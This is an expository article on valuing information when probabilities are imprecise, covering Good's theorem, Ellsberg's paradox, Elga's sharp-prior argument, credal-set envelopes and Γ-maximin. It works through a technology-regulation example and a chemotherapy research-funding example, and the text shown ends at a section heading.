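# Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities and Ambiguity

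## Valuing information with and without known probabilities

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before choosing than by choosing at once. Value-of-information analysis, a part of decision theory, estimates this value. A hospital could use it to decide whether to run a trial before adopting a treatment, and a regulator could use it to decide whether to wait for a safety test. Iskandar (2026) notes in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* that the analysis is a standard tool in health care for deciding which research to fund.

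The usual calculation needs a single probability distribution over whatever the decision-maker is unsure of, and the evidence often does not supply one. Two defensible reviews of the same studies can produce different distributions, and experts can differ widely about an event with no track record. Philosophers and statisticians use the term "imprecise probabilities" for such cases, while economists use "ambiguity", meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The value of information in such cases remains disputed, mostly because people disagree about how to choose without settled probabilities.

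### The calculation with one prior

Suppose an agency must either allow a new technology or restrict it. Allowing it has a payoff of +10 if the technology is harmless and −90 if it is hazardous. Restricting it has a payoff of 0 in both cases. Let p be the probability that the technology is hazardous. The value of p determines the agency's prior, which is the probability distribution it holds before new information arrives.

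Proceeding has an expected payoff of 10(1 − p) − 90p, or 10 − 100p, which is positive when p is below 0.10. An agency with p = 0.05 should proceed, for an expected payoff of 5. An agency with p = 0.20 should restrict and get 0, since proceeding would lose 10 on average.

Now let the agency learn the truth before it acts. Write a for an act, sᵢ for a possible state of the world, and u(a, sᵢ) for the payoff of that act in that state. The expected value of perfect information, EVPI, is

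EVPI = Σᵢ P(sᵢ) maxₐ u(a, sᵢ) − maxₐ Σᵢ P(sᵢ) u(a, sᵢ).

In the first term the agency picks the best act for each state and then averages. In the second it averages first and has to pick one act for all states. An informed agency proceeds only when the technology is harmless, so the first term is 10(1 − p). The second term depends on what the agency would have done anyway:

- If p is below 0.10 it would have proceeded, and EVPI is 10(1 − p) − (10 − 100p) = 90p. This is the chance of a hazard times the loss that the knowledge averts.
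- If p is above 0.10 it would have restricted, and EVPI is 10(1 − p). This is the chance that the technology is harmless times the gain that the knowledge unlocks.

EVPI is therefore the smaller of 90p and 10(1 − p). It peaks at 9 when p = 0.10, where the agency is indifferent between its options, and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1, where there is no uncertainty to resolve.

Real studies seldom reveal the truth with certainty. Suppose a forecast raises an alarm in 80% of hazardous cases and 10% of harmless ones. Following the forecast means proceeding only if there is no alarm. Harmless technologies then go ahead 90% of the time, which contributes 0.9 × 10 × (1 − p) to the expected payoff, and hazardous ones go ahead 20% of the time, which contributes 0.2 × (−90) × p. The total expected payoff is 9 − 27p.

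The expected value of sample information, EVSI, has the same form as EVPI, with the possible results eₖ of the study in place of the states:

EVSI = Σₖ P(eₖ) maxₐ Σᵢ P(sᵢ | eₖ) u(a, sᵢ) − maxₐ Σᵢ P(sᵢ) u(a, sᵢ).

Following the forecast is better than always proceeding when p exceeds 1/73, about 0.014, and better than always restricting when p is below 1/3. Between those limits, EVSI is 73p − 1 for an agency that would otherwise have proceeded and 9 − 27p for one that would otherwise have restricted. At p = 0.05, EVSI is 2.65, compared with 4.5 for perfect information. Outside those limits, the forecast is worth nothing because the agency would make the same choice whatever the forecast.

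### Good's theorem

EVSI was never negative in that example, and with a single prior it never is, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in a 1967 note. Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why, if a probability is always relative to some body of evidence, the one based on more evidence is the better guide to action (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

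The proof is short. For each act a and each possible result eₖ, define

f(a, k) = Σᵢ P(sᵢ) P(eₖ | sᵢ) u(a, sᵢ),

which is the part of the act's expected payoff that comes from the cases where eₖ turns up. Adding f(a, k) over all the results gives the act's ordinary expected payoff, so choosing now is worth maxₐ Σₖ f(a, k). By Bayes' rule, learning first and then choosing is worth Σₖ maxₐ f(a, k). Let a* be the act that is best without the information. For every k, the largest f(a, k) is at least f(a*, k), because a* is one of the acts still on offer. Add these inequalities up over k and the result is

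Σₖ maxₐ f(a, k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ f(a, k).

The two sides are equal only when a single act is best whatever the result. As Bradley and Steele (2016) put it in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, the average of the maxima is at least as high as the maximum average. Here is f(a, k) for the agency with p = 0.05.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −2.65 | 7.65 | 5.00 |
| Restrict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
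| Better act in each column | 0 | 7.65 | 7.65 |

Without the forecast, the agency has to choose a whole row, and the best row is worth 5. The forecast lets it choose the best entry in each column, which is worth 7.65, and the difference is the 2.65 found above.

Good made no great claim to originality, and the idea was older. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had it in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages he never published. Ramsey used a geometric argument. The expected payoff of the best act, plotted against the probability p, is a convex curve, so a straight line between any two of its points lies on or above it. For the agency, the curve falls from 10 at p = 0 to zero at p = 0.10 and stays flat from there. With perfect information, the agency's expected payoff lies on the straight line from 10 at p = 0 to zero at p = 1, and the vertical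 gap between this line and the curve is EVPI. An imperfect signal moves p to one of two values on either side of its starting value. The average payoff then lies on the shorter line between the curve's points at those two values, which also cannot fall below the curve.

Torsell adds Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931. L. J. Savage proved a version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which gave subjective expected utility theory its standard form. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer analyzed the value of sampling information in 1961, and Good acknowledged their influence.

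The guarantee covers only expectations. Bradley and Steele stress that an unlucky person can end up worse off for having learned. At p = 0.05 the forecast raises an alarm 13.5% of the time, and about 70% of those alarms are false. With each false alarm, the agency restricts a harmless technology and forgoes 10. It still gains on average because the true alarms, though rarer, save it 90 each.

Information also counts as "free" only if it costs nothing and learning it does not change the payoffs of the acts. Bradley and Steele give the examples of a friend who offers to reveal the end of a novel or the details of a surprise party. The friend charges nothing, but the knowledge spoils something the person was looking forward to, so a correct model would count that loss against the information. Skyrms uses an example from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello must keep a match dry until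 it is needed. When the time comes, he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check, but that test used up the match.

Skyrms points out a further assumption, that the decision-maker is certain that they will update by Bayes' rule and then pick the best act. Someone who expects to be brainwashed on hearing the result has no reason to want it. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that milder doubts about one's own updating can also make it rational to refuse free, relevant information.

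All of this assumes the single distribution P that appears in every formula. Without it, Good's guarantee can fail, and Bradley and Steele show that a person following some rules for acting on several priors at once would pay to stay ignorant.

### When the evidence leaves the prior open

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where numerical probabilities are available, from uncertainty, where they are not. Many later theorists thought the distinction made no difference to behaviour. Ramsey and Savage held that a person's bets reveal their probabilities, even without statistics to base them on. Someone who would rather stake a prize on one event than on another regards it as more likely, and if all the person's bets are consistent in the required ways, an observer can calculate numerical probabilities from them.

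Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes bets on which most people's choices are inconsistent with any assignment of probabilities. One urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A second holds exactly 50 of each. A person wins $100 for naming the colour of a ball drawn at random. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but for each colour, they would rather bet on the second urn than the first. If those choices revealed probabilities, red and black in the first urn would each have a probability below one half, and the two would add up to less than one.

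The same conflict arises with a single urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but they also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize for yellow added to both. Under the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's axioms, outcomes on which two options pay the same should not affect the choice between them, so the added prize should not change the preference. No probability distribution makes red more likely than black and also makes "red or yellow" less likely than "black or yellow".

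Ellsberg's data were thin. He reported answers to hypothetical questions, gathered, he admitted, under "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", though an almost identical experiment by the economist John Chipman gave similar results. The article was persuasive because of how people responded once they saw that their choices conflicted with the axioms. Some, including Schlaifer, held to the axioms. Raiffa was tempted by the choices they forbid and felt guilty about it. But a number of careful people, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked him, decided on reflection to keep their choices and give up the axioms.

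Ellsberg's explanation was that people respond not only to payoffs and likelihoods but also to how much information they have about the likelihoods, how reliable it is, and whether it is consistent. Ellsberg called this the ambiguity of the information. A little evidence reduces ambiguity only slightly. After seeing a sample of two or four balls from the unknown urn, split evenly between the colours, people were willing to pay somewhat more to bet on that urn, but still much less than for the urn with the known mix. The even split gave them no reason to favour red or black, so any value the sample had for them did not come from helping them choose a colour.

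Ambiguity in this sense is different from complete ignorance. The person facing the three-colour urn knows that one ball in three is red. What remains open is how the other two thirds divide, and Ellsberg wrote out the possibilities as the set of all distributions (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ), with λ anywhere from 0 to 2/3. A set of this kind, containing every probability distribution that the evidence leaves open, is a credal set. (Bradley and Steele use the word "representor".)

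Suppose the agency is in the same position, with evidence showing only that p lies between 0.02 and 0.30 and nothing to favour one value over another. Its credal set then has one member for each value of p in that range. The agency still knows exactly how often the forecast raises an alarm, which is in 80% of hazardous cases and 10% of harmless ones. This assumption is generous, since a new forecasting method may have no better track record than the technology it is used to assess, but it confines the imprecision to p.

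When evidence arrives, the natural way to update such a set is to apply Bayes' rule to every member separately and collect the results. Bradley and Steele call this generalized conditioning. For a credal set C, a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

C(H | E) = { P(H | E) : P in C, P(E) > 0 }.

If the prior probability of hazard is 0.02, the low end of the agency's range, an alarm raises it to 0.14 and silence lowers it to 0.0045. If the prior is 0.30, the high end, an alarm raises it to 0.77 and silence lowers it to 0.087. Every prior in the range therefore leads to a probability above the cut-off of 0.10 after an alarm and below it after silence, so the agency should restrict in the first case and proceed in the second. A weaker forecast could easily have left a range with values on both sides of the cut-off.

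### Why a set of priors needs a rule for acting

The value of the forecast is still unsettled, because the value of information is measured against choosing now, and the credal set does not settle what the agency should do now. Proceeding has an expected payoff of 8 at p = 0.02 and −20 at p = 0.30, while restricting has a payoff of 0 whatever the value of p. Proceeding is therefore better on some of the priors and worse on others, and the evidence gives no ground for choosing among them.

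A single prior ranks the options and supplies the weights for averaging over what the agency might learn. Iskandar traces the difficulty to the fact that a credal set does neither. EVPI is 1.8 at p = 0.02, 9 at p = 0.10 and 7 at p = 0.30, while EVSI is 0.46, 6.3 and 0.9 at the same points. Iskandar calls such a range of single-prior values the fixed-measure envelope. Both measures peak inside the range of p, so an analyst who checked only the most optimistic and most pessimistic priors would miss the highest value.

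The range of values across the priors is sometimes enough to decide whether the agency should buy the forecast. If the forecast costs 0.4, it is worth buying under every prior in the set, and if it costs 7, it is worth buying under none. If it costs 3, it is worth buying only when p is between about 0.055 and 0.22, so the range alone doesn't settle the decision.

The same thing happens in applied work. Iskandar reanalysed a standard test case from health economics, the choice between usual care and a costlier drug that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Under one reference distribution, the drug was better by about £150 per patient, and perfect information was worth about £329 per patient. Iskandar then varied the estimates of the drug's effect, the baseline risk and the hospital death rate among defensible sources, which gave twelve distributions. The better treatment changed with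 the source for the drug's effect. The value of perfect information ranged from £84 to £514, but the upper figure depended on the choice to include mixtures of the distributions. With only the twelve original distributions, the maximum would have been about £349.

Making a decision with a credal set requires a rule for choosing between acts whose expected payoffs are ranges. Given such a rule, information has what Iskandar calls a rule-specific value. This is the rule's score for the best plan available to someone who will see the signal, minus its score for the best act available to someone who will not. The value depends on which of the many available rules is used.

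Γ-maximin, which economists call maxmin expected utility, chooses the option whose lowest expected value over the credal set is highest. Plain maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, and is equivalent to Γ-maximin when the evidence rules out no distribution. Weighted rules average an option's lowest and highest expected values in a fixed proportion. The smooth ambiguity model weights the candidate distributions and penalizes options whose expected value varies widely across them. Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest expected shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. Info-gap theory starts from a best estimate and a requirement that the outcome must meet, and prefers the option that would still meet the requirement if the estimate were badly wrong.

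Two further rules narrow the options without necessarily selecting one. An option is E-admissible if it is best under at least one distribution in the set, and maximal if no single alternative beats it under every distribution. Under either rule, the agency could still proceed or restrict. Iskandar notes that the rules therefore yield no single value of information until someone adds a way to choose among the remaining options.

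An analyst can also avoid choosing a rule by picking a single best guess for p, however uncertain, and using the EVPI and EVSI formulas unchanged.

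## The case for a single best-guess probability

The agency has to allow the technology or restrict it, however wide the range for p, and each choice makes sense for only some values of p. Either way, it acts as if it had settled on a trade-off between the harm of a hazard and the benefit of a harmless technology. People who favour a single prior conclude that the agency should state its best guess for p openly so that others can criticize it, and use the same number for every choice.

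A best guess also restores Good's theorem. The theorem holds even if the guess is inaccurate, so its guarantee is weaker than it sounds, and someone with a badly wrong prior could still misuse a signal. The agency doesn't face this risk, because at every p in its range, following the forecast is better than always proceeding or always restricting.

A single choice only places p above or below some cut-off, so it is consistent with many priors. The argument for adopting exactly one prior comes from considering several choices together.

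### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to defend any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and giving a range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest. Elga objects that nobody can give an acceptable account of how such a range should guide action.

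Suppose a person's probability for some claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, is the range from 10% to 80%. The person cares only about money and values each dollar equally. They know they will be offered two bets in quick succession and will learn nothing in between.

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets earns $5 whatever happens, and refusing both earns nothing. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person would accept at least one. Anyone with a single prior would do so, because at least one of the bets has a positive expected value whatever probability they assign to H. *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani 2016) shows that Bet A has a positive expected value if that probability is below 3/5, and Bet B does if it is above 2/5.

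For the person with the range, the expected value of Bet A runs from −$5 to $12.50 and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Many rules for credal sets permit any option that is best under at least one prior in the set. Refusing A is best if H has probability 80%, and refusing B is best if H has probability 10%. Under such a rule, the person may therefore refuse both bets and pass up a sure gain.

Elga considers several repairs. In one, the person bets as if H had a probability of 45%, the midpoint of the range. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to them. But if the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is odd for it to support a price of exactly $45. In another repair, people narrow their range to fit whatever they have just done. Someone who puts on a raincoat would then have to become more confident of rain, although the choice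 of coat is no evidence about the weather.

The remaining repairs require the person to stick to a plan, or to avoid sequences of choices that are irrational as a whole. Both requirements imply that someone who has refused Bet A must accept Bet B, while someone who was only ever offered Bet B may refuse it. Elga replies that the two people have the same beliefs, face the same possible gains and losses, and care about nothing else, so the same choices must be rational for both.

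However, Elga (2012) later conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the argument had missed the worst-case rule Γ-maximin, which escapes it if the person thinks ahead. Mahtani sets out the steps. After accepting A, the person would also accept B, because a sure $5 is better than holding A alone, which has a worst-case expected value of −$5. After refusing A, they would also refuse B, because B alone has a worst-case expected value of −$7.50. They can foresee this at the start, so they are choosing between $5 and nothing, and they accept A. Their choice about B depends on whether they accepted A, but this is justified because B removes a risk if they hold A and creates one if they do not. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga had not ruled out every imprecise model.

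In the errata, Elga adds that Γ-maximin sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information, which is a serious drawback in a rule for valuing information. A person who follows the rule gets the $5 but loses Good's guarantee, while a person with a single prior gets the $5 and keeps the guarantee.

### The reply from Bradley and Steele

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, defend imprecise probabilities without relying on Γ-maximin. They hold that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires, and that a rule may reasonably permit refusing both bets as long as it doesn't require it. On this view, a person deciding about Bet B only has to choose well now, since they can no longer change what they did about Bet A. That seems less convincing when the person knew from the start that both bets would be offered and that taking both would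 guarantee $5. But Elga admits to having no argument for the premise beyond its appeal, and asks readers to picture someone who turns down both bets.

A reply that is harder to dismiss, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* attributes to Bradley and Steele, is that Elga's reasoning would also rule out incommensurable goods, where neither is better and they are not equally good. Someone who cannot rank a career in music against one in medicine could also make two choices, each reasonable by itself, and end up worse off than necessary. Few people would conclude that every pair of careers must have a ranking. The encyclopedia adds that sets of probabilities could still be the right way to describe belief even if no good decision rule existed, but that is of limited help to an agency, which has to act on its beliefs.

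Mahtani thinks Elga's argument can be strengthened. The defence of Γ-maximin works because the person can predict at Bet A what they will do at Bet B. Someone who follows a permissive rule can't make that prediction, since the rule will allow either choice at Bet B. Mahtani argues more generally that people with imprecise probabilities will bet in unstable and unpredictable ways, which would undermine the defence for other rules too. Mahtani allows that there may be an answer to this, though it would have drawbacks.

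Later writers have looked for rules that forbid refusing both bets without the drawbacks of Γ-maximin. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, examines proposals by Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud. All three correctly forbid refusing both of Elga's bets, because no single prior supports doing so. Bradley then offers Ellsberg's two choices one after the other, with a fresh draw from the urn for each. People commonly prefer the known odds in both choices, but no single prior supports that pattern either, so the three proposals have trouble allowing it.

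How much one loses by adopting a single prior therefore depends largely on whether one regards the usual choices in Ellsberg's cases as reasonable. A single prior rules out those choices, which made credal sets attractive in the first place, but this is no loss to someone who regards them as mistakes.

### Testing the best guess against other priors

Elga allows that the same evidence might permit several priors, provided that each person holds exactly one. His conclusion therefore doesn't determine which number to use, and an agency with a best guess of 0.05 may face a critic whose best guess of 0.20 is just as defensible.

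If the agency has good grounds for weighting the rival priors, it can average them. Equal weights on 0.02 and 0.30 give p = 0.16. The midpoint of the range is also 0.16, but averaging whole distributions is safer than taking the midpoint for each event separately. In errata, Elga credits Moss with an example of someone who uses midpoints and whose bets fit no single distribution. Iskandar agrees that averaging is appropriate when the weights are credible, and proposes a different check for when they are not.

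Let T(P) be an ordinary value of information, such as EVPI or EVSI, calculated with the prior P. The fixed-measure envelope over a credal set C is the interval from the lowest to the highest of these values:

[ inf T(P), sup T(P) ], with P ranging over C.

The measure is "fixed" because each value uses one distribution throughout. For the agency, the envelope runs from 1.8 to 9 for EVPI and from 0.46 to 6.3 for the forecast's EVSI. Iskandar suggests reporting how far the best guess lies from each end. At p = 0.05, EVPI is 4.5, so an agency that reported only that figure could understate EVPI by up to 4.5 or overstate it by up to 2.7, depending on the prior.

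A credal set usually contains infinitely many priors, but EVPI has a shape that shortens the search. For each act a, let Dₐ be its shortfall, the amount by which its payoff falls below that of the best act for the true state. EVPI is then the expected shortfall of the act that has the smallest one:

EVPI(P) = minₐ E_P[Dₐ].

The agency's expected shortfall is 90p if it proceeds and 10(1 − p) if it restricts, and the EVPI is the smaller of the two. The smaller of two linear functions is concave, so the EVPI of a mixture of priors is never below the weighted average of their separate EVPIs. The EVPI is 1.8 at p = 0.02 and 7 at p = 0.30, an average of 4.4, but it is 8.4 at the averaged prior of 0.16. Someone who averages the two priors is unsure both which one is right and what will happen, and perfect information makes both doubts irrelevant to the choice.

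It follows that the lowest EVPI always lies at a corner of the credal set, meaning a prior that is not a mixture of others in the set. If the set consists of a finite list of priors and their mixtures, an analyst can find the minimum exactly by checking the list. Checking the corners can miss the highest EVPI, which may lie in the interior, typically where two acts are equally good.

Finding the maximum takes a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem in which every expression is a weighted sum. Let G₁, …, G_K be the listed priors, let Dₖₐ be the expected shortfall of act a under Gₖ, and let wₖ be the weight on Gₖ in a mixture. The program is:

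maximize t, subject to t ≤ Σₖ wₖDₖₐ for every act a, Σₖ wₖ = 1 and every wₖ ≥ 0.

The largest possible t is the top of the envelope. The program mixes the two ends of the agency's range until proceeding and restricting have the same expected shortfall.

| Expected shortfall | p = 0.02 | p = 0.30 | Mixture: 5/7 on 0.02, 2/7 on 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1.8 | 27 | 9 |
| Restrict | 9.8 | 7 | 9 |
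| EVPI (the smaller) | 1.8 | 7 | 9 |

The mixture gives p = 0.10, the point at which the agency is indifferent between its options. Iskandar also derives a limit on how much EVPI can change between two priors. For the agency, the limit is 0.9 per percentage point of difference in p. EVPI rises at exactly that rate between p = 0.02 and p = 0.10, so even small disagreements about p in that range have a noticeable effect on EVPI.

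In general, both the lowest and the highest EVSI can lie in the interior of the credal set, and the linear program no longer applies. The forecast's value is concave between 0.02 and 0.30 because following the forecast is the best plan throughout that range. It is not concave on a wider range, since it stays at zero until p reaches 1/73 and then rises. Iskandar constructs a small example with two acts in which the information has no value at either corner of the credal set but is worth about 0.36 at a mixture of them. An analyst who checked only the corners would reject a study that is worth doing under some priors in the set. If one act is best in advance under every prior, the highest EVSI lies at a corner, though the lowest may still be elsewhere. Otherwise the analyst has to search the interior, and too coarse a search will make the envelope look narrower than it is.

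### The envelope in a treatment decision

Iskandar's chemotherapy example shows how much can depend on the choice of prior. The model follows patients through outpatient care, hospital, recovery and death, and values a year of life in full health at £20,000. The twelve generating distributions combine three estimates of the drug's effect (from a trial alone, pooled evidence, and a more conservative reading) with two estimates of the baseline risk of hospital care and two of the hospital death rate.

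The reference distribution uses the pooled estimate, and almost all of its EVPI of £329 per patient comes from uncertainty about the drug's effect. The lowest EVPI in the envelope, £84, comes from a distribution that uses the trial-only estimate. The linear program finds the highest, £514, by putting 37% of the weight on a distribution that uses the trial-only estimate and 63% on one that uses the conservative estimate. Under this mixture, the drug and usual care are equally good.

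Without mixtures, the highest value of research would be only £349 per patient. But someone testing a single best guess has a good reason to include mixtures, because a person who must hold one prior and can't tell which reading of the evidence is correct will hold some mixture of the candidates. If research had to be worth £400 per patient to justify its cost, it would not be justified under any of the twelve distributions alone, but it would be under some of the mixtures.

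Iskandar compares the envelope with three thresholds for the value per patient above which research would be worthwhile.

| Threshold | Reference prior alone (£329) | Whole envelope (£84 to £514) |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | Worthwhile | Worthwhile under every prior |
| £250 | Worthwhile | Depends on the prior |
| £800 | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile under any prior |

Critics of the reference prior can accept the decision it implies at £50 and £800 without giving up their objections, but not at £250. There, an analyst who reported only the £329 would hide the disagreement. The same problem arises with real trials. Under the reference prior, the value of a trial rises from about £97 per patient with 20 people in each arm to £320 with 2,000. For the larger trial, values range from about £78 to £339 across the twelve distributions.

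Iskandar presents the envelope as a diagnostic, not a rule for choosing, and it doesn't settle whether a funder should pay for the research at £250. It puts no weights on the priors, so the middle of the interval is not an estimate, and the share of the interval above £250 is not the probability that research is worthwhile. A funder committed to the reference prior would pay, since £329 is more than £250, but one who prefers the trial-only estimate could reasonably refuse. The analysis does show that the drug's effect is the input they most need to argue about.

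An envelope also depends on which priors the analyst includes. If the agency had considered only values of p from 0.02 to 0.05, the forecast's EVSI would have ranged from 0.46 to 2.65, and a price of 3 would have looked too high under every prior. The full range includes p = 0.10, where the forecast is worth more than twice that price.

Information can also be worth more than the top of the envelope to an agency whose best guess is wrong. Each value in the envelope is calculated as if the agency would have made the right choice for that prior without the information. Suppose the agency's best guess is 0.05, so it would proceed, but p is really 0.30. Proceeding then has an expected payoff of −20, and following the forecast has an expected payoff of 0.9. The forecast improves the agency's expected payoff by 20.9, more than three times the highest value in the EVSI envelope. Information can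 also be worth more than the whole envelope to someone who uses Γ-maximin, as Iskandar proves for perfect information.

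## Judging options by their worst expected value

Γ-maximin ranks options by their lowest expected payoff over the credal set, so it doesn't require a best guess. The lowest expected payoff is −20 for proceeding and 0 for restricting, so the agency restricts.

The lowest expected payoff is the least the chosen option can average under any distribution in the set, though the agency may still do worse through bad luck. Iskandar thinks the rule suits a payer or regulator who needs a conclusion that holds under every distribution compatible with the evidence. Such a regulator answers to people with different priors, and can tell each of them that the option's expected payoff is at least this minimum under their own assumptions.

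### The axioms and the reasons for the rule

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule its standard foundation. They consider acts that yield a lottery with known odds in each state of the world. A half-and-half mixture of two acts gives, in each state, an even chance of what either act would have given there. They place six conditions on a person's preferences:

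- Weak order: the person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
- Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
- Monotonicity: an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- Certainty-independence: mixing two acts in the same proportion with a constant act, which yields the same lottery in every state, leaves their order unchanged.
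- Uncertainty aversion: if two acts are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- Non-degeneracy: the person is not indifferent between all acts.

The first five hold exactly when there is a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of distributions such that the person weakly prefers f to g whenever

min E_P[u(f)] ≥ min E_P[u(g)], with each minimum taken over P in C,

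and never otherwise. The sixth makes C unique.

Ordinary expected utility theory has a stronger version of the fourth condition, in which mixing with any act must preserve the order. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging. Someone might be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black in Ellsberg's urn, which holds the two colours in an unknown ratio. If they toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, their chance of winning is one half whatever the ratio. The stronger condition would make the coin toss exactly as good as a bet on either colour, although only the toss removes the ambiguity. Certainty-independence avoids the problem because it covers only mixing with constant acts, which can't hedge anything.

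The rule also permits the usual choices in Ellsberg's three-colour case. The worst-case probability of winning is 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for a bet on black. It is 2/3 for a bet on "black or yellow" and 1/3 for a bet on "red or yellow". Someone following the rule therefore prefers red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second, as most people do.

However, a person with a single prior also satisfies all six conditions, because C may have just one member. The axioms allow a larger set but give no reason to have one. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin offered a reason in 1982. Someone who knows two tennis players well and someone who knows nothing about them may both give each player a 50% chance of winning. The first person's estimate is much more reliable, and Gärdenfors and Sahlin thought it reasonable to bet differently in the two cases.

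In their account, a person first discards the distributions whose reliability falls below some threshold and then applies the worst-case rule to the rest. The threshold depends on how much "epistemic risk" the person will take, meaning the risk of discarding the correct distribution. Someone willing to take more of this risk sets a higher threshold and discards more distributions.

### What information is worth under the rule

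Under Γ-maximin, the value of information is the best guaranteed expected payoff with the signal minus the best guaranteed expected payoff without it:

max over plans of min E_P[payoff of the plan] − max over acts of min E_P[payoff of the act].

A plan assigns an act to each possible signal, and the agency commits to it in advance. Without information, the agency can guarantee an expected payoff of at most 0, by restricting. With perfect information, its expected payoff is 10(1 − p), which has a minimum of 7 at p = 0.30. Perfect information is therefore worth 7 − 0 = 7.

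The forecast has two possible results, so there are four plans.

| Plan | Expected payoff | Lowest value for p from 0.02 to 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 10 − 100p | −20 |
| Always restrict | 0 | 0 |
| Proceed only if there is no alarm | 9 − 27p | 0.9 |
| Proceed only if there is an alarm | 1 − 73p | −20.9 |

Following the forecast has the highest worst-case expected value, and the forecast is worth 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. An agency using this rule would not pay 3 for it, while an agency acting on a best guess of p = 0.10 would pay up to 6.3.

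Both results match the single-prior values at p = 0.30. Restricting has the same payoff at every p, and each of the other plans does worst at 0.30, so the agency values information as if it were sure that p was 0.30.

Two of the four plans ignore the forecast, so its value can't be negative as long as the agency commits to a plan. If the agency instead reapplies the rule after each signal, it may prefer to refuse free information. But *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) proves that, for one class of credal sets, a more informative study is always worth at least as much as a less informative one, even to someone who applies the worst-case rule only after seeing the data.

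Economists have long known that a small amount of information can be worth nothing, because it is too weak to change anyone's choice, while a larger amount is valuable. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount by how far a study is expected to move a reference prior, and assumes that the decision-maker gets the most useful study for any given amount. Information then has diminishing returns, both for someone with a single prior and for someone using the worst-case rule with randomized choices, because a small chance of a very good study is itself a small amount of information. For example, a one-in-ten chance of learning the truth is worth 0.7 to the agency, which is a tenth of the value of perfect information and nearly as much as the forecast is worth.

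### How the value can exceed that under every prior

The agency's worst-case values are the same as those at one of its priors, but this is not true in general. Iskandar gives an example with two actions and two states.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | +1 | −1 |
| Action B | −1 | +1 |

The evidence doesn't rule out any distribution, so the probability x of state 1 can be anything from 0 to 1. Someone with a single prior expects 2x − 1 from action A and 1 − 2x from action B, so the better action is worth |2x − 1|. With perfect information they always get +1, so their EVPI is 1 − |2x − 1|, which is 1 at x = 1/2 and falls to 0 at x = 0 and x = 1.

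Under Γ-maximin, both actions guarantee only −1, because A yields −1 if x is 0 and B yields −1 if x is 1. Perfect information raises the guarantee to +1, so it is worth 2, twice its highest value under any single prior.

This happens because A and B have their worst expected payoffs under different distributions. The worst-case rule values A as if state 2 were certain and B as if state 1 were certain. No single prior gives both actions a negative expected payoff, since B's is positive whenever A's is negative. A person with one prior therefore expects at least 0 without information and can gain at most 1 from having it.

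Tossing a coin to choose between the actions has an expected payoff of 0 in both states. This raises the best guaranteed expected payoff without information from −1 to 0 and lowers the value of perfect information to 1. It is the same hedge as tossing a coin to choose between red and black in Ellsberg's urn.

If the decision-maker can randomize freely, the worst-case value of perfect information never exceeds the top of the fixed-measure envelope. To see why, let P* be the prior under which the best available act has the lowest expected payoff. By the minimax theorem, a randomized choice can guarantee that expected payoff without information. With perfect information, the guarantee can't be higher than the informed decision-maker's expected payoff under P*. The worst-case value, which is the difference between the two guarantees, is therefore no more than the ordinary EVPI at P*, which is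 in the envelope.

Iskandar excludes randomized choices because health services usually choose between named treatments and often can't assign them by lot. A regulator would also struggle to defend deciding a safety question by coin toss. Allowing randomization wouldn't change the agency's choice, because proceeding with probability q has a worst expected payoff of −20q, so any chance of proceeding lowers the guaranteed expected payoff.

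In the chemotherapy decision, the worst-case value of perfect information is about £189 per patient. This lies inside the envelope but well below the £329 under the reference prior. With a threshold of £250, a payer using the worst-case rule would turn down research that it would accept under the reference prior.

The £189 is easier to calculate than the top of the envelope. A plan's expected payoff under a mixture of priors is a weighted average of its expected payoffs under each of them, so it can't be lower than the lowest of those. The analyst therefore only has to check the twelve original distributions, even if mixtures of them are allowed. Valuing an actual trial is harder because the analyst has to search over plans, and the plan with the highest worst-case expected payoff may not be the best plan under any of the twelve.

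### The charge of overcaution

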